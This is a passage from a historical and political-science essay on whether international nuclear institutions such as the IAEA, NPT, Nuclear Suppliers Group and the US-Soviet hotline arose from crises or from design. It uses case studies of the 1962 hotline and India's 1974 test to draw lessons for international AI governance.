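# Nuclear institutions built crisis by crisis, and what that implies for AI governance

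## The claim and the nuclear bodies it is about

More than fifty international institutions govern nuclear technology, up from a handful in the early 1970s, and no single authority oversees them all. Some are treaties, some are permanent organisations with staff and budgets, and many are informal groups of governments with no legal standing. They deal with the spread of nuclear weapons, weapons tests, trade in nuclear equipment, accidents at power stations and the theft of radioactive material.

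A common reading of the history of international nuclear institutions is that nobody planned the system as a whole, and that each part was added after a shock, meaning a sudden and widely noticed event that exposed a gap in the existing rules. These shocks include India's nuclear test in 1974, the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, the discovery in 1991 of Iraq's secret weapons programme, and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some writers on artificial intelligence now cite this history as evidence that international AI institutions will also have to wait for a disaster.

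### The main institutions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, began work in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not turn nuclear material into weapons. In its early years, the help was more important than the checking. The agency also publishes safety standards and sends expert missions to countries that ask for them. Elbahtimy, in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, an explainer for the Fiker Institute, puts the agency's regular budget for 2024 at about €430 million, which most specialists consider too little for the work.

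The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It has 191 parties. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. In Article I they promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to acquire them. All other members promise in Article II not to acquire any, and in Article III they accept IAEA checks on their nuclear material. The treaty has no inspectors of its own. Article IV affirms members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits them to negotiate on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, most recently in New York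 in April and May 2026. *When the cornerstone cracks* (Wunderlich and Bandarra, 2026) reports a recurring sense of pessimism at that meeting.

Safeguards connect the agency to the treaty. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University describes the IAEA's task as independently verifying that states do not misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. Much as in a financial audit, a state declares what nuclear material it holds and where, and records what enters and leaves each site. Inspectors check these records against their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits.

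How much inspectors may see depends on the agreement the state has signed. Israel, India and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular facilities or materials. NPT members without nuclear weapons must accept a comprehensive agreement, under which the IAEA checks all the nuclear material they declare. These checks can miss material that a state hasn't declared. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement from 1997, gives inspectors wider access and more information so that they can also look for undeclared activities.

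Export controls apply earlier, before a country has the equipment. Article III forbids NPT members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply, but the treaty doesn't list the items. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporting governments that first met in 1971, worked out what the article covers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a second such group formed a few years later, went further than the treaty, and its members now make comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply. Neither group can make legally binding rules, so it is up to each government to put the common guidelines into national law.

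Nuclear safety and nuclear security are often confused. Safety means preventing accidents and limiting the damage when one happens. Security means preventing theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts by people who have no right to the material or the site. A cooling pump that fails because of a worn bearing is a safety problem, but an intruder disabling the same pump is a security problem. The two fields employ different people, who treat information differently. Safety engineers want operators to publish their mistakes so that others can learn from them, while security officers have good reason to keep guard rotas secret. The government of the country concerned is mainly responsible for both safety and security. It cannot be responsible for safeguards, because their purpose is to check the government's own conduct.

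### Two forms of the claim

The claim about shocks has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that every nuclear body was created in response to a shock and would not exist without one. One well-documented exception is enough to refute it. The weak version is that shocks determined when most major additions to the nuclear institutions were made. It allows for proposals that had been shelved for years and for bodies that no crisis preceded. Refuting it would require showing that most major additions came at times unrelated to any shock, or would soon have been made anyway.

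*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) comes closest in recent writing to the strong form of the claim. Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, holds that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis", and traces the IAEA to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He is writing about global institutions in general, and his main examples are the League of Nations and the United Nations. He grants that states sometimes act quickly, as they did in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, which is a long delay for a response to a crisis.

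Most others make a weaker claim. Lewis Dunn, who led the American delegation to the 1985 review conference of the NPT, has argued that shocks to the system can be catalysts for productive change. He says only that they can be, and his point concerns repairing an existing system more than creating new bodies. Elbahtimy calls the evolution of the non-proliferation system "mostly a story of reactive, organic adaptation", with components that answered "specific needs and sometimes crises". He singles out four moments: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, India's test, the Iraqi discovery, and the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan's black market in nuclear technology, which he groups with the 2001 attacks.

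Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, extend the point to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They write that international governance regimes "have rarely emerged from foresight alone", and Chernobyl is among their first examples. But they discuss it in only a few sentences, and the three crises they examine in detail are the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Chesterman covers the IAEA in half a sentence. These arguments rely heavily on the nuclear case, given how briefly they describe it.

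Other writers see more intention in the record. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the strains in AI governance, notes that international authority covers verification and reporting while national authorities keep domestic safety and physical protection, and says the architecture "was explicitly designed for this allocation". This only partly contradicts the strong form, since states could have chosen deliberately what to keep at home and still have added the international bodies one at a time. The European Leadership Network's *Commentary pack 2024* (2024) counts the NPT among arrangements that states designed under bipolarity, when two superpowers dominated world politics. On that view, the balance of power explains more than any single alarm does.

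### The institutions in order of date

The table lists the main treaties, bodies and informal groups since the 1950s, except the treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals. The last column gives the popular attribution, the event that general accounts usually name as the cause. Each of these attributions is a hypothesis that needs testing.

| Year | Treaty, body or group | What it does | Event usually named as the cause |
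|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation | Assesses radiation levels and their effects | Fallout from weapons tests, above all the American test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 |
| 1957 | IAEA | Promotes peaceful uses; applies safeguards | Hiroshima and Nagasaki (1945), or President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech (1953) |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Cuban missile crisis (1962); alarm over fallout |
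| 1967 | Treaty of Tlatelolco | Keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America | Cuban missile crisis |
| 1968 | NPT | Limits the spread of nuclear weapons | China's first test (1964); sometimes the Cuban missile crisis |
| 1971 | Zangger Committee | Interprets the NPT's export rules | None; a follow-up to the NPT |
| 1974–75 | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Coordinates stricter export controls | India's test (1974) |
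| 1980 | Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | Protects material in international transport | No single event; fear of terrorism in the 1970s |
| 1986 | Conventions on early notification and on assistance | Require warning of an accident; arrange help | Chernobyl (1986) |
| 1987 | Missile Technology Control Regime | Coordinates export controls on missiles | No single event; the spread of missile programmes |
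| 1989 | World Association of Nuclear Operators | Runs safety reviews among power companies | Chernobyl |
| 1992 | Cooperative Threat Reduction programme | Pays to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons | Collapse of the Soviet Union (1991) |
| 1994 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Sets safety duties for nuclear power stations | Chernobyl |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | Bans all nuclear test explosions | No single event; the end of the Cold War |
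| 1997 | Additional Protocol | Widens the access of IAEA inspectors | Iraq's secret programme (1991) |
| 2002 | IAEA nuclear security plan | Helps states to guard material and sites | Attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 2003 | Proliferation Security Initiative | Coordinates the interception of illicit cargoes | 2001 attacks; the stopping of a ship with North Korean missiles (2002) |
| 2004 | UN Security Council Resolution 1540 | Obliges all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups | 2001 attacks; the exposure of the Khan network |
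| 2005 | Nuclear Terrorism Convention | Makes acts of nuclear terrorism crimes | 2001 attacks |
| 2010–16 | Nuclear security summits | Gathered leaders' pledges on securing material | Fear of nuclear terrorism after 2001 |
| 2017 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Bans nuclear weapons for its members | No single event; a humanitarian campaign and impatience over disarmament |

Sixteen of these twenty-one rows list an event, and ten of the sixteen trace back to four shocks: India's test, Chernobyl, Iraq and the 2001 attacks. A different selection would change the count somewhat, but even the popular account has no triggering event for five of the institutions, which counts against the strong form of the claim.

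The attributions are also less settled than a table makes them look. For the NPT, the New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* starts from the "Irish Resolution", which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1961, before both the Cuban crisis and the Chinese test. It called on states with nuclear weapons not to transfer them and on other states not to acquire them, obligations that later became Articles I and II. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, stresses the fear in 1968 that dozens of states would have the bomb within a generation. Elbahtimy cites the Cuban crisis, but also the superpowers' wish to keep allies such as West Germany from going nuclear and the demands of newly independent states. So the treaty has at least three candidate origins: the 1961 resolution, the expected spread of the bomb and the Cuban crisis.

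A smaller difficulty is the NSG's founding date. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), another Washington institute, seven countries formed what became the NSG in 1975 in response to India's explosion. According to other accounts, the suppliers met in 1974, and the group did not publish its guidelines until 1978. The response took a few months or about four years, depending on which date is treated as the founding.

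Hindsight is a more general problem. Nuclear history has so many alarms that a writer looking for one in the few years before any founding date will usually find it. The timing is therefore weak evidence that a shock led to a body's creation. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after the event, or a government that dropped a longstanding objection.

### Why the question matters for AI

Many proposals for international AI institutions divide verification, safety standards, emergency response and scientific assessment among separate bodies, and cite the nuclear division of labour as a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, finds that nuclear models are especially prominent in discussions of safety standards, monitoring and verification. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes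 an International AI Agency to monitor national regulation, and a separate agreement under which only compliant states could import the most advanced AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) relies on the same pairing, in which the NPT contains the commitments and the IAEA verifies them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international forum based in China, draws more broadly on multilateral governance in other fields and proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. A separate UN panel on AI already exists for scientific assessment, and according to Chesterman it first convened in July 2026. The nuclear division of labour is a precedent for planning an AI equivalent now if states worked it out in advance, but if they built it crisis by crisis, it shows only that separate bodies can share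 the work, and not whether governments would agree to create them before something goes wrong.

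## What "crisis-driven" and "designed" mean

"Crisis-driven" and "designed" describe different things, although people who call the nuclear institutions crisis-driven often mean that nobody designed them. A crisis may explain why governments acted in a particular year, while design concerns how they decided what to build. Political scientists have mostly studied the two separately, and their theories help make the claim about nuclear history precise enough to test.

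### Deliberate design

Deliberate design means choosing an institution's tasks, members and powers in advance to fit a defined problem. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), give the best-known account of how states do this. They assume that states use international institutions to further their own goals and shape them accordingly, so the large differences between institutions are not random. They define an institution as any explicit arrangement that governments or other international actors have negotiated, from a two-page treaty to an organisation with thousands of staff.

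They compare institutions on five features:

- Membership: who may join, and whether the institution is open to all states or only some.
- Scope: which issues it covers.
- Centralization: whether a single body carries out important tasks, such as collecting information or judging disputes.
- Control: how members take decisions, including who has a veto.
- Flexibility: how the rules cope with surprises, for example through an escape clause or a date for renegotiation.

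The right choice on each depends on what makes cooperation difficult. Sometimes several agreements would benefit everyone, but states disagree about which to adopt. Canada and the United States, for instance, may know how many salmon their boats will catch in a season and still argue over each country's share. In other cases the main problem is the temptation to cheat, the number of states involved and the inequalities between them, or uncertainty about what other states want and are doing.

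Koremenos and colleagues cite the NPT as an example, and read its offer of peaceful nuclear technology as a side payment to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The negotiators widened the treaty's scope to make its main bargain acceptable. IAEA inspection also fits their theory, since a government that can't see inside its neighbour's nuclear plants has good reason to want a central body that can.

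The theory counts so much as design that the nuclear record could hardly contradict it. Koremenos and colleagues accept that institutions depend on earlier outcomes, that states often modify them in stages, and that even trial and error can be rational. They say conscious design is the most important mechanism of institutional change, but not the only one. By this standard, fifty years of additions to the nuclear system could pass as rational design if each addition served a purpose when states made it. The narrower definition, in which states choose in advance for a defined problem, is more useful here because a planned set of AI bodies would require that kind of design.

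In a footnote, the three also exclude crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term considerations. Most of the nuclear cases still count, because the exclusion covers how states behave during a crisis, and the negotiators of nuclear agreements usually met afterwards, when they had time to think about the longer term.

### Critical junctures, path dependence and layering

Historical institutionalism is a school of political science that explains institutions by the sequence of events that produced them. Its central idea is path dependence, the way earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which became hard to replace once typists had learned it and manufacturers were building it. Koremenos and colleagues point to Japan and Germany, which have never managed to reverse the 1944–45 decision that left them out of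 the UN Security Council's permanent membership. Path dependence may also take the form of a reactive sequence, in which each new institution provokes the response that leads to the next.

Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Economic, ideological and organisational limits on political action relax, and powerful actors have more options. Their decisions then start a path-dependent process, and the options narrow again.

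Capoccia and Kelemen complain that scholars use the term "critical juncture" too casually, and several of their warnings apply to nuclear history. One is that a juncture is always critical for a particular institution. The same year might transform inspection and leave reactor safety unchanged, so calling a year critical for the whole nuclear system is not very informative. Another is that a critical juncture need not end in change. Governments may seriously consider a reform and then return to the old arrangement, and a historian who studies only successful reforms will overestimate what crises achieve. A fair test of the claim about shocks must therefore include shocks that produced no institution.

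They also distinguish critical junctures from tipping points. At a tipping point, causes that have built up slowly pass a threshold, and change then comes quickly. The outcome had been growing more likely for years before the final event, and another event would probably have triggered it too. Suppose exporters' worries about nuclear trade had risen steadily for a decade before they agreed on controls. A test explosion in the last year of that decade would then be a tipping point, even if newspapers treated it as the cause.

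Finally, Capoccia and Kelemen warn that path dependence can begin with a choice by a few people in authority. Economists often explain it by many small accidents, as when drivers on an island drift towards one side of the road until everyone has to follow. But in Europe, Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French practice to much of the continent. To understand a nuclear institution, it therefore helps to know which governments could have blocked it and why they chose not to.

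Institutions can also change without a juncture. In layering, states add new rules or bodies to old ones without replacing them. The Additional Protocol is an example, since it leaves the older safeguards agreements in force. Layering appeals to negotiators because they don't have to reopen a bargain that took years to reach, but the old rules keep whatever weaknesses they had.

In *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics* (1999), Thelen finds more common ground between the rational-choice and historical schools than scholars usually assume. In her account, they differ mainly in emphasis, with rational-choice scholars studying how institutions coordinate behaviour and keep it stable, and historical institutionalists studying how those institutions emerged.

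### Focusing events and policy windows

Neither school says much about how an alarming event leads to a decision, but two American political scientists who study domestic policy have worked on this directly. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. It draws attention to a problem and gives people who already wanted a reform a new argument for it. In Birkland's account, a disaster may change little unless an organised group is ready to use it.

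John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains where the reforms come from. Kingdon studied health and transport policy in Washington and described three streams that run largely independently: the problems officials worry about, the proposals specialists are developing, and the political mood. Specialists may promote a proposal for years without success. Then a policy window opens, because a problem has become urgent or a new government has taken office, and someone presents the proposal as the answer. Windows close quickly, which favours proposals that are ready.

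In the theory of rational design, states start with a problem and work out an institution to fit it. Kingdon's account reverses this order. The solution may be older than the problem its supporters attach it to, and it may fit that problem rather badly.

Applying either idea to international institutions takes some care. A national government can act alone once a window opens at home, but a treaty needs the window to be open in every country whose agreement matters. Governments can also see the same event differently. A nuclear test that alarms reactor suppliers may be a source of pride in the country that carried it out.

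### Shocks in the history of non-proliferation

Scholars of international security have made little use of historical institutionalism. Solingen and Wan (2016) try to change that in *Critical junctures, developmental pathways, and incremental change in security institutions*, applying it to the different security paths of East Asia and the Middle East and to the evolution of the nuclear non-proliferation regime. They argue that the approach is valuable for examining how critical junctures shape security arrangements, but they also examine incremental change. That combination suits the nuclear case, where institutions kept adjusting slowly between shocks.

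In a separate paper, Wilfred Wan treats the non-proliferation regime as a firewall against the spread of nuclear weapons and of the equipment, materials and knowledge needed to make them. He links the regime's turning points to particular shocks, which revealed that this spread was already happening or raised fears that it would begin or speed up. He argues that these shocks explain both when the regime changed and how it changed.

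The distinction between revelation and fear is useful because the two should lead to different reforms. When an event reveals a hidden programme, officials can find the rule that failed and repair it. A fear is less specific, and governments may respond to it in many places at once. The discovery in Iraq was clearly a revelation, the attacks of 11 September mainly created fear, and India's test did some of both. Wan's theory covers only shocks related to the spread of weapons, so it excludes Chernobyl, which was a reactor accident. It therefore can't settle whether nuclear institutions in general were built crisis by crisis.

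### How shocks and design combine

An institution can be both crisis-driven and designed. A shock puts a subject on the agenda, and specialists who may have worked on it for years then write the text. The result can look like a hurried reaction to a disaster in the newspapers, even though the drafts show patient legal work.

The answer also depends on whether one is looking at a single body or the whole set. Each body may suit its own problem even if nobody planned how they would fit together. A well-designed treaty is therefore no evidence against accretion, the growth of a set of institutions by successive additions without an overall plan. Planning a set of AI institutions requires more than designing one body carefully, so a successful treaty that states negotiated after an accident would be only a partial precedent for proposals to do so.

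The statement that a shock caused an institution is ambiguous too. It can mean any of the following:

- The shock supplied the idea. Nobody had proposed such an institution before, and its content answers something that the event revealed.
- The shock supplied the votes. The proposal already existed, but governments whose consent was necessary had refused it or shown no interest, and the event changed their position.
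- The shock set the date. Governments were already moving towards agreement, and the event brought the signing forward.

One shock can do several of these at once, but they have very different consequences for planning ahead. If shocks supply the ideas, drafting institutions beforehand is of little use, because the next disaster will show that the drafts addressed the wrong danger. If shocks supply the votes, drafts are valuable but won't be adopted until a shock occurs. If shocks only determine the timing, patient diplomacy would create the institutions without a disaster, though perhaps too late to prevent one.

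### The four questions

No single theory separates these possibilities, but together they suggest four questions to ask of each case:

1. Was the proposal older than the shock?
2. What did the shock change?
3. What kind of institution resulted?
4. Would it have come anyway?

The first question follows from Kingdon's idea of waiting solutions, and dated drafts and speeches can usually answer it. A call for cooperation doesn't count for much unless it contains the main features of the later institution. The evidence for the second question would again be a changed draft or a dropped objection. The third covers the five features of rational design and whether states created a new body or extended an old one.

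The fourth is the hardest, because it concerns something that didn't happen. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend reconstructing the decisions step by step, identifying the options the decision-makers really had, and comparing what happened with what could have happened. The result is a judgement of probability, which is stronger where negotiations were visibly advancing or stuck before the shock.

### A small case: the Moscow–Washington hotline

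In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Their leaders, John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, could not contact each other directly. Messages went through ordinary diplomatic channels, and *Time* magazine reported in 1963 that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours. Eight months after the crisis the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline, and general accounts treat it as a product of the crisis.

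The hotline was proposed before the Cuban missile crisis. Miller (2020) writes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that people had raised the idea without success as early as 1958. On 20 March 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American Sunday magazine *Parade*, published an open letter to the American and Soviet leaders about accidental war. This Day in Quotes, a website on the origins of phrases, links him to the later sense of the term "hot line". Eighteen months before the crisis, a six-page CIA memorandum, *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961), considered a line between the Kremlin and the White House.

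*Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), traces the official proposals that followed through the disarmament talks. In September 1961 Kennedy proposed an international commission to study ways of reducing the risk of war, including the risk from "failure of communication". An American draft treaty of April 1962 went further and called for rapid and reliable communications among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet draft of March had no such provision, but Moscow added a similar one in July. So both governments had proposed better communication between leaders in writing three months before the crisis.

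But they had put it inside much larger packages. FAS notes that the Soviet measures could not be separated from the rest of Moscow's disarmament programme. Kennedy did not seem in a hurry. According to the history website Realtime1960s, a reporter asked him at a news conference on 23 July 1962 whether he planned a direct emergency telephone line to Khrushchev. He said he had not planned one, and that the problem at the time was a difference of viewpoint, not communications.

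On 12 December 1962, after the crisis, the United States submitted a working paper to the disarmament conference in Geneva. It proposed several measures against accidental war, including a communications link between major capitals, which governments could adopt together or separately. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, it did so on condition that the link would not form part of a general disarmament treaty. This reversal is the clearest effect of the crisis in the record, because Moscow had tied better communications to general disarmament in July 1962.

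The crisis may also have removed opposition inside Washington. Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* states that a presidential task force recommended a hotline in 1961 and that the danger over Cuba overcame objections from the military and the State Department. An educational publisher's blog post is weak evidence for a claim about internal government debates, although Kennedy's answer in July 1962 is consistent with the claim.

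The resulting institution was small and well suited to its problem, which was mainly that each leader might misread what the other was doing in an emergency. Membership narrowed from the heads of government and the UN Secretary-General to two states. The question of admitting others was still open in April, when the New Zealand newspaper *Press* ran the headline *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest* (1963). The link was for emergencies, but the Americans had argued against listing in advance the situations in which leaders might use it. There was no central office. Under the memorandum of 20 June 1963, each government ran the equipment on its own territory and promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. A radio circuit would take over if the wire failed, and the two sides could agree to add a second wire. *Time* reported that Kennedy preferred a teletype, which prints typed messages,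 because a few heated words by telephone might lead to war.

The American proposals of 1961 and 1962 had included observation posts and exchanges of military missions, but the 1963 memorandum covered only the hotline. The White House (1963) described the agreement as "a limited but practical step forward". The two governments then kept adding to the hotline. FAS records that a 1971 agreement introduced satellite circuits and left the unmodified parts of the 1963 memorandum in force. The old wire stayed as a backup after the satellites began working in 1978. This layering came out of ordinary arms-control negotiations and better technology.

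The hotline might have come without the crisis, since it was cheap, both governments had already endorsed the principle, and neither had to give up any weapons. But in 1962 it was attached to proposals that were making no progress, and waiting for the whole package to be agreed would have taken a long time. The *Press* article of 10 April 1963 reported that delegates in Geneva had made no progress on a test ban or general disarmament, and that the Soviet delegate, Tsarapkin, called the agreement in principle on the hotline the conference's only positive achievement. The idea predated the crisis, but the crisis created the support that got it adopted when it was.

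A reasonable guess is that without the Cuban crisis, the two sides would have created a hotline by about 1971. According to FAS, the delegations to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks negotiated an agreement on nuclear accidents that year alongside the hotline's satellite upgrade, and a first direct link would have fitted easily into the same discussions. If so, the crisis brought the hotline forward by about eight years. This guess assumes that the talks would have happened without the crisis, which is far from certain.

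## India's 1974 test: a shock that sped up a plan already in motion

Exporting countries were already negotiating rules for nuclear trade when India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, although popular accounts treat the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) as a response to the explosion. One group of exporters had been bargaining since 1971, and less than eight weeks before the test American officials had proposed new talks with other suppliers. Within a year of the test, seven exporting countries had met in London as a separate group to negotiate similar rules, and their meetings became the NSG.

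### The Zangger Committee and the trigger list

The NPT's export rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling nuclear material, but the treaty doesn't define the phrase. An exporter who read it narrowly could win sales from one who read it broadly. The Zangger Committee, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, met informally in Vienna to settle the meaning. According to the committee's own history, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), its members also wanted conditions of sale that would keep commercial competition fair.

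According to the committee's history, fifteen states took part in these talks. The *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), from the US National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee, lists them: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. The Soviet Union stayed outside but agreed to follow the committee's rules, while France made no such promise.

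The committee's main product was a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers safeguards. A member may sell a listed item only if the IAEA can inspect the nuclear material that the buyer will produce, process or use with it. A country outside the NPT could therefore still buy a reactor if inspectors could check its fuel. By March 1974 the list covered nine reactor items, including complete reactors, control rods and heavy water. It also covered plants that make reactor fuel, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel. These two worried officials more because either can produce material for a bomb.

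The treaty mentions only material and equipment, so the committee's rules left out technology, meaning the designs and know-how a country could use to build its own plant. The rules also applied only to what the exporter had supplied, so a buyer could keep its other facilities closed to inspectors.

Members had largely settled the list before India's test. The committee told the 2026 NPT review conference that it had reached consensus in 1972, although its older history gives the date as 1974. Both dates can be right because, according to the American paper, members had agreed on the items, but several would not finally commit themselves until France accepted the list too. The IAEA published the members' commitments on 3 September 1974, three and a half months after the explosion. India's test may not have broken the deadlock, since members had already planned to review the list that September.

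### The American plan of March 1974

A committee of senior officials from several agencies completed the American paper on 25 March 1974. President Nixon had asked a fairly narrow question the previous October, about the terms on which the United States should sell highly enriched uranium for foreign power stations. The officials widened it, arguing that many countries would soon have large amounts of plutonium and that the spread of enrichment plants might soon matter more than American uranium sales. They recommended that the United States begin talks on new constraints with other suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology within several months.

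They also had commercial reasons, since common terms would stop foreign competitors from winning sales by asking for fewer safeguards. They were already concerned about India, which had asked American companies to help with a heavy-water plant and a reactor but had refused international safeguards on them. The officials cited this as one reason the US Atomic Energy Commission had tightened its rules on foreign work in 1972, two years before the test.

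The National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee wanted to talk to suppliers one at a time or in small groups, and did not propose a new international group. It would start with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which were jointly developing the gas centrifuge, an enrichment machine that suits small and easily hidden plants. France, South Africa and Japan would follow, and possibly the Soviet Union eventually. The officials thought the Zangger Committee was the wrong place for these talks because its members discussed only what the NPT strictly required.

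*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) draws on research by Isabelle Anstey to show that Western exporters had already held supplier meetings in the 1960s, after India began looking for a power reactor. They came to understand the problem better but never built a coordinated system, mainly because France insisted on deciding each export case by case. American officials had a proposal ready in 1974, but also a decade of evidence that France might block it.

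### What the test changed in Washington

India's plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. Canada agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed, which is partly why the reactor had no international safeguards. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The Nixon administration, then deep in the Watergate scandal, publicly played down the test.

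Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had been dismissive of the NPT, but on 3 June, sixteen days after the test, he issued a directive endorsing consultations with suppliers on common principles for enrichment exports. In the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), William Burr traces the decisions that followed and places this directive directly after the March paper. The sequence is a good example of Kingdon's policy window.

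In July two officials recommended adding a forum where exporters could work out common policies, an idea the March paper had not contained. Kissinger approved it at a staff meeting on 2 August, though he did not want the United States to go "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" when proliferation threatened other countries first. Later that month his advisers offered him a large public conference or a quiet meeting of the most advanced exporters, and he chose the quiet meeting.

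American officials approached Moscow in October. The Soviet Union exported little nuclear equipment, but it had co-sponsored the NPT and could become a major supplier. The officials worried that it would dislike being the only communist state in a group of American allies, so they planned to describe the first members as the nucleus of a larger group. The State Department's *Talks on Reactor Safeguards and Related Matters with the Soviets* (1974), a memorandum of 5 October, contained five proposed undertakings. One ruled out peaceful nuclear explosions by states without nuclear weapons, a clear reply to India, which had described its test as a peaceful explosion.

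The table compares these proposals with the March plan and with the guidelines that the suppliers completed in November 1975.

| Issue | American plan, March 1974 | American proposals, October 1974 | Suppliers' guidelines, November 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of cooperation | Talks with single suppliers or small groups | A conference of leading exporters | Common policies that each government applies itself |
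| Enrichment and reprocessing | Preferably in multinational plants | "Special restraints", including multinational plants | Restraint; multinational control encouraged |
| Safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities | No such condition, but a preference for NPT members | Required for enrichment and reprocessing exports | Not required |
| Regions at risk of conflict | Possible refusal of enrichment equipment | Stringent conditions | Consultation among suppliers |

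After the test, American officials made their demands stricter and chose a more ambitious way to pursue them. By the end of 1975 they had given up much of the added strictness, mostly to keep France in the group.

### What French participation cost

France had refused to sign the NPT, so it would not join a committee that existed to interpret the treaty. Yet the other exporters would find it hard to act without France. The March paper had warned that France might sell listed items without safeguards, and that in the worst case the Zangger arrangement could collapse. West Germany and Japan were also unlikely to join a new group without France. Charles Van Doren, an American official, told the British that it might have been wiser to write the Zangger rules more broadly, without tying them to the treaty. A separate group could apply its rules to suppliers whether or not they had signed the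 treaty.

The French government worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, but it didn't want to join what poorer countries might see as a cartel. By late December 1974, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend a meeting of nuclear suppliers, while West Germany was waiting for France. President Ford had raised the matter with the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, that month. Months of secret talks followed before Kissinger gave the French ambassador three assurances on 18 April 1975. The suppliers would decide by consensus, their decisions would not affect existing contracts, and their meetings would be informal and confidential.

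The Nuclear Suppliers Group held its first meeting in London on 23 April 1975. Some accounts give the year as 1974, and the National Security Archive gives the day as 25 April. The best evidence for the date is *Follow-on Nuclear Suppliers Conference*, a memorandum that Elliott and Lodal of the National Security Council staff wrote for Kissinger before the second meeting in June. It lists the participants as the United States, Britain, Canada, West Germany, France, the Soviet Union and Japan. The group's own account, *Why was the NSG created?*, also gives 1975. The earlier year fits the American preparations, since the United States had sent its proposals to the other six countries in November 1974.

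In April the seven generally agreed that buyers should promise not to make nuclear explosives, accept safeguards on what they bought, guard it properly and attach the same conditions if they resold it. They disagreed about comprehensive safeguards, which would also cover facilities a buyer had built itself. Canada pressed hardest for this condition. The British believed in July that four of the seven supported it and that two more would follow if France agreed. But French officials considered it "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", and Elliott and Lodal reported that the others would not accept stricter terms than France did.

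Kissinger had included comprehensive safeguards in the American proposals, but he would not risk losing France over them. The French suggested requiring safeguards on any material a buyer produced in an exported plant, which they said would have almost the same effect. That rule would have worked for a reactor like CIRUS, but it would not have covered a plant that a country built on its own.

The suppliers completed their guidelines in November 1975. Besides the conditions in the table, the summary of Springsteen's (1975) memorandum in *Nuclear Suppliers Guidelines* mentions promises not to produce explosive devices and physical security for installations and materials. The suppliers based their trigger list on Zangger's but added technology, including the know-how to run a centrifuge plant. The United States had also wanted to require suppliers to take part in enrichment and reprocessing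 plants abroad, but other members reduced this to a recommendation. George Vest, who led much of the American negotiation, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements but warned that they could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own.

### The test or the export boom

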